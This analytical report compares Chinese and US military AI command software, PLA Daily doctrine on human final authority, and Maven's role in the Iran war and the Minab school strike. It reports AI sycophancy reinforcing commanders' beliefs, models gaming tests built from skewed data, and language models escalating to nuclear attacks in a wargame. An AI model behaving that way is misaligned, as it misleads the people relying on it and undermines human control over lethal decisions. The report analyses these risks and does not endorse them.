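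Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that the AI commander is in a laboratory at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. According to Casawi's *World’s first AI military commander developed and confined in a Chinese lab*, which appears to be a repost of the same story, the researchers limited its memory so that it forgets some of what it has learned, as people do. They initially gave it a calm, steady character but can adjust its personality.

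The virtual commander has the highest position in the simulation and can give tasks to every simulated force without anyone's approval, but it has no authority over real units. If it loses a simulated war, the researchers can restart the program.

It could still influence real operations indirectly. If one blockade plan succeeded in 700 of 1,000 simulated campaigns and another in 600, the staff would have a reason to prefer the first, although no officer had watched most of the decisions behind those totals. The totals would also depend on how closely the virtual commander resembled the real one. Jia's team modeled a calm strategist who quickly finds workable plans, whereas the PLA complains that some of its commanders cannot judge a situation or decide in time. A plan that needs a brilliant commander could therefore do well in the simulation and badly under an average one.

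War Skull is an older PLA wargaming system. Its second generation appeared in 2020 and uses interchangeable strategies to adapt to different opponents, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, which draws on a Taiwanese defense institute. It is uncertain how well this adaptability would transfer to real combat, where complicated situations produce behavior the designers did not expect. A wargame's software needs rules for how radars fail and how enemies react, and a real enemy may act outside them.

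Researchers are now also adding language models to this work. *Building a Visual Combat Experiment System with Large Model Technology* (*基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建*, 2026) proposes combining language models, vision models and multiple agents to simulate how opposing forces interact. The system would help staff study a battle but would not give the models control over real forces.

### Software that directs real equipment

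The best public example of AI directing real equipment is the Intelligent Precision Strike System from Norinco, a state-owned arms company. Defense One reports that the system took part in a PLA exercise before or around the November 2024 Zhuhai airshow. It sent out drones, used their data to build a picture of the battlefield, tracked targets, planned strikes and distributed firing information. According to a video at Norinco's airshow booth, it did almost all of this autonomously, but people gave the commands to fire.

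On that description, the system had permission to task the drones and to recommend strikes. The officer's order to fire was an important limit on its discretion, but it came after the software had decided where to look, which objects to follow and how to attack them. If the drones overlooked a launcher, the officer would have no chance to order a strike on it.

In the Karakoram exercise, the engineer first defined the problem himself, then left the rest to the network-repair software. The officer with Norinco's drones, by contrast, had to rely on software for a picture of the battlefield.

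The evidence for the autonomy of Norinco's system is a sales video, and Defense One gives no results for missed or mistaken targets. The exercise does show that the PLA has tried the system with real drones, while the journal papers do not establish that their designs have had a comparable trial.

The table sorts the main projects by the most they are allowed to do.

| Project | Highest permission | Maturity |
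| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier flight-operations reader | Read and summarize | Prototype with a measured score |
| Qiu and colleagues' command-data design | Recommend plans | Prototype with one demonstration |
| Aiwu | Recommend plans | Prototype tested on an earthquake scenario |
| Kill-web agents | Recommend links between sensors and weapons | Prototype tested on an air-defense scenario |
| Carrier-deck scheduler | Recommend schedules | Concept paper |
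| Virtual commander | Task simulated forces | Laboratory simulation |
| Controller for more than 80 aircraft | Task aircraft | Procurement request |
| Network-repair software | Task communications circuits | Exercise; may not use AI |
| Norinco's strike system | Task drones and recommend strikes | Exercise |

No public source confirms that the PLA has fielded any of these systems as AI command software. Secrecy may partly explain this, since the PLA has good reason to hide software its headquarters depend on. The table is therefore a better guide to what Chinese institutions are trying than to the most advanced system they have.

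### What the leadership wants next

Xi has since made military AI a more explicit priority. On July 30, 2026, he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make wider use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and develop its network information system, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). The aim was to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese report uses *tixi* for "system" in that phrase, the word PLA theorists use for a system of systems.

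Xi also asked for rigorous combat-oriented testing and better supervision of major projects. The published summary mentions no AI program with authority to make command decisions. "Unmanned" technologies could mean drones as easily as headquarters software, so his instructions are stronger evidence of coming investment than of any change in who makes command decisions.

Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes two articles on command in the August issue of *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology wrote that algorithms should help commanders process information and develop plans.

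How much authority the proposals would give AI depends on which decisions they would automate. Choosing which radar follows a contact would be a modest role, similar to what air-defense software has long done, while choosing which ship to attack would go well beyond the strike system in Norinco's video. Sizov's account is secondhand and translated, so it is not possible to tell from the word "automate" which of these Zhu meant.

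The US-Israeli war on Iran has added to the pressure. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reports on a PLA Daily commentary that called the war a turning point and the first in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations, and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. PLA Daily has also repeatedly assured readers that human commanders keep final authority, as Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

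On October 1, 2026, the newspaper published a more cautious article, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"). It argued that for muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons to change war, armies also had to change their organization, tactics and command. On a smaller scale, when a PLA headquarters installs planning software, someone still has to decide which officer may act on the software's recommendations.

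## Where Chinese military writers draw the limit on AI decisions

Since at least 2018, PLA Daily, the newspaper of the CMC, has held that software may sort information and draft options, but that a human commander must make the final decision and bear responsibility for it. In a blockade, for example, a program could compare radar reports, identify a tanker trying to slip through and list three ways to stop it. An officer would choose one and be responsible if the tanker sank.

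A PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 described the division of labor as "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. The slogan does not quite fit the rest of the article, which called for machines to analyze data and suggest actions, which is part of planning. Software that executes plans also needs permission to task units, not just to recommend actions. Taken literally, the slogan would rule out most prototypes in Chinese journals, because they draft plans and leave execution to people.

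A December 2026 article in the newspaper, *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command skill can meet the challenge of algorithms"), instead divides work between algorithms and people by ability. In the article's account, algorithms calculate quickly, recognize patterns and process large amounts of information, while people understand complicated situations, make value judgments and bear ultimate responsibility.

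### Why a human has to decide

The main argument is about responsibility. With one unstated step (the second) filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Decisions in war cost lives, so somebody has to be responsible for them.
2. A responsible decision-maker must be able to examine what he did, explain it and accept punishment.
3. AI cannot reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them.
4. A human commander therefore has to make the final decision.

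The first three steps are plausible, but they don't fully support the fourth. A theater commander is responsible for what his destroyer captains do, even though he makes few of their decisions. He could be responsible in the same way for a ship's gun that he had allowed to fire automatically. The argument requires a person to be responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't establish how much the software may do before that person checks it.

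Lim finds that PLA Daily's writers discuss autonomy in the usual three grades: a human *in* the loop approves each action, a human *on* the loop watches and can intervene, and with a human *out of* the loop the machine acts alone. The writers accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy as long as they keep the power to step in.

A second argument is about competence. The New Year's Eve article said that AI works within the bounds of its algorithms and rarely has original ideas, whereas a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weakness. The newspaper may rely so heavily on the argument from responsibility because, unlike this one, it does not weaken as AI improves.

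According to the article, even advanced systems such as autonomous missile defense typically rely on human operators for the final decision. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode is an exception, because there is no time to wait for an operator to decide.

### Counting the articles

Lim's August 2026 study measured how often PLA Daily repeats the position. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and searched their full text for combinations of keywords. He counted an article as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

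| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | about 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | about 3.4-fold |

The assertion therefore spread faster than AI coverage in general, rising from about 4.7 percent of the AI articles to 6.1 percent. But Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. Most of the growth thus came from more writing about AI in command, and only a little came from writers making the assertion more often when they discussed the subject.

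The search is also limited because, as Lim acknowledges, it counts ways of framing an issue without interpreting each article. "Human-in-the-loop" could appear in a description of American policy as well as in a statement of Chinese principle.

The articles mostly give professional reasons for the commander's authority. Lim found language about commanders and the battlefield well over 20 times as often as language about party control. He warns against overinterpreting this ratio, because the PLA does not separate professional duty from party control, and an argument about the battlefield can still serve a political purpose.

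PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, so the count is good evidence of what the institution is willing to say in public year after year, but not of what officers privately believe. A newspaper article also isn't an order. The joint doctrine could make the principle binding, but outsiders don't know whether it mentions AI. A single article is weak evidence of policy because PLA Daily also prints proposals that would give machines much more to do, but this position looks official because the paper keeps repeating it.

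### Errors that an officer might not notice

Giving a person the final decision prevents mistakes only if he can tell when the software is wrong. PLA writers have described several kinds of error that he might miss.

One problem is that no one may be able to trace how a model reached its recommendation. The New Year's Eve article treated the commander's final decision as a safeguard against the "black-box" errors that can result. That decision is a safeguard if the commander has other information to compare with the recommendation, but it adds little protection if he has only the recommendation and a minute to decide.

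Chinese military writers also worry about skewed training data. Lim counted about 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of data. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some warned that a model trained on unrepresentative data might direct fire at secondary targets. For example, if most of the training data came from exercises in which the enemy's fuel trucks were easy to find and its command vehicles were well hidden, the model might learn to prefer fuel trucks. It would still score well in any test built from the same exercises. PLA writers call this the "high score, low ability" trap.

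In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are plainly wrong. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA Daily article blamed training methods and user feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they like, and a model trained on those ratings learns to please them. The PLA Daily article said sycophancy was far more dangerous in military work than in daily life, because it could put commanders in "information cocoons", where they see only what supports their existing opinion.

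Suppose a commander expects an enemy fleet to approach from the south. He asks a sycophantic model for signs of a southern approach, and it finds some. He then asks for a plan to meet the fleet and gets a good one. The model never mentions the weaker but growing evidence of ships to the east. The commander has made every decision himself, as the official position requires, and the mistake was his to begin with. Requiring a human to decide protects against a machine's errors much better than against a human error that the machine repeats. Headquarters would also need someone assigned to argue for the eastern approach, or a second model whose instructions leave out the commander's view.

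A November 2026 article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), argues more generally that better sensors and faster computers have made the battlefield more transparent but have not removed uncertainty from command. Uncertainty is now present in every link of the chain, where it is harder to see. For example, a satellite analyst may mark a contact as "probably a destroyer". If the mapping software has only one symbol for destroyers, the map omits the "probably", and a planning program may then assign missiles to what could be a tanker.

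Software can also remove alternatives before an officer sees them. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding how intelligentized war changes cognition"), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng propose leaving qualitative judgments to people and quantitative ones to machines. Algorithms would filter out unreliable or redundant information and give the commander ranked results instead of raw data. They would also list possible plans, with the current chance of success and the cost of each, and the commander would pick the most adaptable one without waiting for a perfect plan.

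That is sensible when time is short. But if a program generates 40 plans and shows the commander the three it ranks highest, it has rejected 37 and he rejects only two. Zhang Guangshan and Meng present this as a benefit because it frees him to think about strategy. Whether it is one depends on how well the program's ranking matches his own, and he can't check that without looking at some of the plans it rejected.

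Two other PLA Daily contributors, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao, were more cautious in June 2026. Their article *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command") warns that a flood of information cannot fully dispel the fog of war and may create new kinds of it. It argues that commanders should get better data but still practice deciding without it. Zhu and Cai also worry that a general who can see every unit may become absorbed in local details and stifle his subordinates' initiative. They want him to control the key nodes and forces and to adjust the detail in his orders to the mission, the environment and his subordinates' abilities.

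### What specialists worried about in 2020–22

Chinese specialists had raised technical doubts before language models reached most headquarters. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12.

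These writers doubted that the PLA could keep its networks secure and its communications working in a high-intensity war. They also complained about military data, high-end sensors, weak technical standards and inadequate testing. Many had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough, because it might attack friendly forces or civilians, cause or escalate a war, or perform poorly in combat.

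These articles are useful because their authors were writing for other specialists, who would have noticed errors about the technology. But Bresnick cautions that some authors had no access to secret programs, and that censorship may have softened or removed criticism. He also does not claim that the articles influenced the PLA.

The latest of the articles date from December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Since then, Chinese institutes have built planning prototypes around language models, and the PLA has tried an AI-assisted strike system with real drones. After the war on Iran, PLA Daily called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare.

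The older doubts remain. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), finds that many PLA decision-makers are only starting to recognize how hard it will be to integrate AI, and that integration might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Testing also seems to be an open problem, since Xi was still asking for more rigorous tests in July 2026. The newer concern is how officers behave once they have the software. Sycophancy matters far more in a program that a general consults about his plan than in one that recognizes submarines by sound.

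### Writers who would give machines more

Some of the same newspaper's contributors expect AI's role to grow well beyond drafting options. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, found that 132 of them dealt with intelligentization, and 40 pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI. Some set out three phases:

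1. AI improves human decisions. A commander preparing for a mission might ask a model about similar wars in history. He hands over no decisions.
2. AI takes part in all of the planning. The commander gives his guidance, and a language model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the whole operational plan. He hands over the drafting, and with it many small choices about routes, timing and ammunition.
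3. AI works from planning through to combat and dominates battlefield decisions. These would presumably include decisions about targets and changes to the plan during the fighting.

The second phase is compatible with the official position if a person approves the plan, but the third is compatible only if "final decision" comes to mean just the decision to begin.

Writers who expected the third phase pointed to AI's high scores in American law and biology examinations, and inferred that it could surpass most commanders. They also argued that an AI might learn to fight without human experience of war, just as AlphaZero learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had studied them. But Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. A program can play millions of games against itself because it can calculate the exact result of every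 move. It cannot calculate a real enemy's reaction to a blockade in the same way.

Other writers in Takagi's survey disagreed. Some argued that AI would approach human intelligence but would not surpass it until a technological "singularity", and that people would dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Several of the optimists knew the objections, and one reply was that new forms of war might make old problems irrelevant, as cars did away with the horse manure on London's streets. The comparison does not explain how a new form of war would fix skewed data or opaque models. Takagi concludes that the PLA is well aware of AI's dangers but may still be overestimating the technology.

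*管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* ("A glimpse of how intelligentized battle management works"), published in December 2026 by Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, proposes a more detailed scheme in which units claim their own targets. The commander states a general intent, and planning software breaks it into tasks with firm limits, such as movement boundaries and periods of radio silence. The system sends the list of tasks to the whole force. Each unit calculates what an attack would achieve and risk, the units compare results, and the best placed one takes the task. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes over.

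People at headquarters still influence which launcher fires by deciding how heavily to count exposure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the common scale gives an enemy ship a value of 10. Launcher A has an 80 percent chance of hitting it, worth 8 points, but firing would expose the launcher, which subtracts 3 and leaves 5. Launcher B has only a 60 percent chance, worth 6 points, but it is well hidden and loses only half a point, so it scores 5.5 and fires. If headquarters had counted exposure half as heavily, A would have scored 6.5 and B 5.75, and A would have fired.

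In this design, software decides which unit attacks which target, and it changes routes or radio frequencies when units get in each other's way. Units may also change their tactics without asking, within their limits. People set the intent, the limits and the scale of values. Zhang Long and colleagues call the matching decentralized, and it is in the sense that no headquarters assigns targets one by one, but whoever sets the scale affects every match at once. This could fit the official position if the commander's final decision is taken to mean the intent. An officer who expected to approve each strike would find that the software and the units had already made many of the decisions.

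#### Rong and Hu on general AI

In January 2025, PLA Daily published a full-page article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as a human being. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he has long experience with the abilities and limits of simulated commanders.

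Rong and Hu expect AGI to make autonomous weapons much more intelligent and to change war more than mechanization or digital networks did. They then ask whether AGI should have authority to fire such weapons. The weapons deter an enemy much less without that authority, but granting it lets a machine make decisions about life and death. They mention an American wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who knows of no case in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one.

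They also doubt that AGI would make war less likely by improving intelligence. Leaders who trust its predictions might become overconfident and gamble, and weapons that favor the attacker would give each side a reason to strike first.

Rong and Hu expect a lot from AGI, but they would not let it make any final decision. They want it to be a creative partner that enlarges a commander's "tactical imagination", and they insist that people must settle ethical and political questions themselves. Their main reason is that they consider human nature the core of war and very hard to reproduce in a machine. AI's present defects are less important to their argument. They are more cautious than Zhang Long and colleagues, who gave a larger role to less powerful technology.

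### What China has promised other countries

Xi's one prominent commitment on this subject at the level of heads of state came in November 2024, when he and US President Joe Biden agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement without inspections or penalties, and Xi gave up little by making it, since a nuclear strike already needs the approval of the highest party leaders.

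The sentence that Xi and Biden agreed on covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not mention the software that would warn of incoming missiles, estimate their targets or prepare options for a reply. If a warning program reported an attack that was not happening, Xi could make a fully human decision based on a false report. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover at least some command software, and the sentence that Xi and Biden agreed on has no such word. It also leaves out conventional missiles.

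China set out its position on other weapons in a working paper submitted in 2022 to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that take them beyond what people expect.

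If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, as the wording suggests, very few ever will, because a military has little use for a weapon it can't switch off. Norinco's strike system falls well outside the definition because people gave the commands to fire. The task-claiming scheme could also fall outside it if somebody could call off an attack. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend them at any time.

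Command software would not meet the first condition, because a program that merges radar reports or recommends a target carries no explosives. The definition covers a missile but not the program that chose its target.

Countries considered a broader text in February 2026 at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command and control. Reuters reported that about a third of the countries present endorsed it and that China and the United States did not.

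## How US command networks divide authority between people and AI

American forces used AI command software throughout the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, whereas most known Chinese projects have run only in laboratories and exercises. The American experience is therefore better evidence of how such software works in war. The United States is also usually contrasted with the PLA because US doctrine favors delegation, though American practice is more centralized than the doctrine.

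### Mission command in manuals and in practice

The US Army's 2019 manual on command, ADP 6-0, describes mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". A superior states the purpose of the operation, the main tasks and the desired result, which together make up the *commander's intent*. Subordinates work out the rest, and if the plan stops making sense, they should depart from it in whatever way best serves the intent.

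Under such orders, a destroyer captain told to keep fuel out of a port might leave his patrol area to chase a tanker if he could not reach his superior. He would need approval first under the approach described in the PLA Daily articles on an operation's "center of gravity."

The words "appropriate to the situation", however, let a commander keep any decision he considers too risky to delegate. Views of that risk can change, even for nuclear weapons. Only the president can order their use today, but in the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders in advance to use them in emergencies, and the arrangement continued under the next two presidents.

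Good communications have also led senior officers to take over small actions. In a 2009 article, "Tactical Generals", the political scientist Peter Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. Leaders have also done this without video links. In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson picked bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch, with only maps and telephones.

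Political leaders can also return decisions to lower levels of command. Current and former officials interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the Trump administration lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of permitted targets. The doctrine of mission command did not change at the time.

The evidence for American micromanagement is largely anecdotal, and people are less likely to report cases in which a general left his captains alone. The evidence shows that a US headquarters can centralize command when it wants to, but not how often it does.

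### Separate networks with some common software

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Defense Department's effort to let any sensor pass data to any headquarters or weapon that could use it. "Combined" means allies are supposed to take part. CJADC2 is a federation of separate programs. The Army has worked on its part through Project Convergence, the Navy through Project Overmatch, and the Air Force through the Advanced Battle Management System. The department tries to make these programs work together through shared data standards.

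One reason to adopt a common data standard is that engineers have to build fewer translators. If each pair of systems needs its own translator, 20 systems require 190. If every system can convert its data to one common format, 20 converters are enough. The Navy and the Army can still use different software, as long as they send information such as a ship's position in a form that both can read.

The PLA's integrated command platform began with a common foundation, on which each service built applications, whereas the American services kept their own foundations and agreed to exchange data. A faulty program inside one American service's network should therefore do less damage elsewhere. A drawback of the arrangement is that the Defense Department still had no framework for guiding its CJADC2 investments or measuring their progress, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal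 programs for Congress, reported in April 2025.

Some software is shared across the federation, though, most importantly the Maven Smart System. A mistake in Maven can reach users in several services and commands at once, so the separate networks underneath it offer less protection than they seem to.

### From a drone picture to a proposed target

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to recognize objects in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, now combines that work with maps, intelligence records and planning tools. Public demonstrations and officials' descriptions suggest roughly the following sequence for a missile launcher parked beside a road:

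1. A drone or satellite photographs the area, and the picture enters the system along with radar data, intercepted signals and older intelligence reports.
2. An image-recognition model marks an object as a possible launcher.
3. The software places the object on a shared map, next to friendly forces and whatever the databases hold about the site.
4. An analyst examines the evidence and either discards the detection or nominates it as a target.
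5. The software proposes aircraft or missiles that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and available weapons.
6. Staff officers and lawyers review the proposal, and a commander with the authority to order the strike approves or rejects it.
7. The order goes to the unit that will fire, and new pictures help analysts judge the damage.

This process now also uses large language models. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, recommends where to look. The New York Times (2026) reported that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

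In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. Officials still describe the process this way. She also said that in an exercise the software had often done worse than people at proposing weapons and an order of attack, but the models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

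Maven greatly reduces staff work. In a 2024 CSET study, Emelia Probasco reported an estimate that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do what had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The reduction also removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

A 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five of the US military's eleven combatant commands, the nearest American equivalent of the PLA's theater commands. By May 2025, the agency in charge counted more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought its own version that year. A photograph in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) shows an officer at the National Guard Bureau near Washington using the system in February 2026.

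### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012. The latest revision that the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March 2026 was from January 2023. That version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The original version did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

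The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need that review.

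This scheme doesn't fit command software well. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon's software to find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones the operator has selected. A program like Maven, which carries no weapon, could therefore propose thousands of targets without triggering the senior review, as long as people selected them. The definition of unacceptable weapons that China gave the UN has the same gap.

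CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should close the gap by treating the whole *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors tighter definitions within the existing structure, since officials and critics already use "autonomous weapon" to mean very different things. The broader definition would bring Maven's recommendations under formal review. It might also cover a lot of routine software, such as a program that schedules tanker aircraft for a strike, so someone would have to decide what to exclude.

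A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

#### The strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set out to speed up military AI. On January 9 his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda. They require wider access to data and more computing power, and they list seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a tight schedule. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes the memoranda for contractors.

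Agent Network is the project most directly relevant to command. The Department of War's strategy (2026) describes it as development of AI agents for battle management and decision support. An agent can carry out a series of steps by itself. It could, for example, request a new satellite image, compare it with an old one and revise a strike plan before an officer had asked for any of this. People decide whether it may also send the plan to a firing unit.

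The strategy also calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of the AI models the department buys. Suppliers would then have less power to set their own limits, and the main restraints would be the law and the department's policies.

*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay by Annett and Giordano from the US National Defense University, interprets the wider push as a change in who holds decision-making authority. That may be right, but the strategy itself does not authorize any program to order a strike. Its clearest effects would be to give programs more data and to change how quickly officers receive new tools.

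### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds or less.

That average exaggerates the haste, because planners had prepared many of the targets long before. If 20 reviewers had each worked a 12-hour shift that day, they would have had about 14 minutes per target, enough to compare a recent photograph with a file but not to investigate a doubtful target. But according to a Washington Post account retold in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists in the weeks before the war, and some of the intelligence on individual targets was several years old.

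Steven Feldstein, a former US official who now studies military technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each package. He also thinks leaders mistook the number of strikes for success. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Maven could help commanders find the next target but could not predict whether hitting it would help end the war.

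### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and attributes the attack to at least two missiles, allegedly American.

Most accounts agree that the underlying error was an outdated database entry. The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once belonged to it. A wall had separated the two for about a decade, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the compound, according to preliminary findings that Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes to The New York Times. The Times's explanation for the outdated entry was that the agency had concentrated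 on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, while the target was connected with Iran's navy.

Accounts of the AI's part differ:

- Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Crust News, a site strongly hostile to the administration, relays this report, and O'Connor describes similar leaks that also mention ignored warnings.
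- Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.
- Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

These accounts can be reconciled. Software that displays a false database entry is working as programmed, and an officer who accepts the entry because it appears on a polished map is relying on the software too much. What Maven or a language model did with this site is still unknown, even after the leaks. It may have recommended the school, moved it up a list or merely stored a target that people had chosen years before. The AI would be nearly irrelevant only in the last case.

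An outdated database can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the official US account, intelligence officers had the wrong location for the intended target, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes listed the embassy at its former address. China has never accepted that explanation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often caused civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

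A staff that works faster can repeat the same unchallenged assumption many more times in a day. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target files are out of date and the sites are now schools. A human in the loop who checks only that the coordinates on the screen match those in the file will approve all 10, while one who looks at a new photograph of each site and recognizes the school in eight of the 10 cases will approve two.

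The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have made the second kind of check. Allam found that in 2025 it ended its program for reducing civilian harm. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one and that the military was using AI instead. Neither report proves that a larger team would have saved the school.

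#### Findings and repairs

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by November 26. In May, Cooper told Congress only that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In July, CNN reported delays to a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

The most important published findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the attack was a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It called the school "clearly identifiable", according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*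 (2026). US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information, so it had no inside account of how Maven handled the target. The State Department later dismissed the report as not credible.

Central Command has since changed its procedures and software. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff must also review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

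Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. This limit is sensible, since a model that wrongly relabeled a barracks as a school would spread the error to every user of the database. But if Maven correctly warns that an entry is wrong and nobody acts on the warning, the old entry will still be there the next time someone plans a strike.

### Scoring the American design

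Maven is the best single system to score because it is widely used and has been used in a war. Its discretion is the hardest of the four measures to judge. Officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, so formally it has no discretion over the use of force. But when people have only minutes to review a file, how the software filters and orders information goes largely unexamined, and no published record shows how often reviewers overruled it.

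| Measure | Score for Maven in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | High: many kinds of data, used for thousands of strikes | O'Connor, on the Iran war |
| Permission | Read and recommend; cannot order strikes or correct official databases | Pentagon officials, as retold by The Yeshiva World |
| Discretion | None over firing; considerable over what reviewers see | Officials in The Yeshiva World; Feldstein's comments to O'Connor on review time |
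| Reversibility | High while a target is only on a list; none after a strike | The Yeshiva World, on reviews of planned targets; Airwars, on the deaths in Minab |

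## Whether centralized command gives AI wider authority

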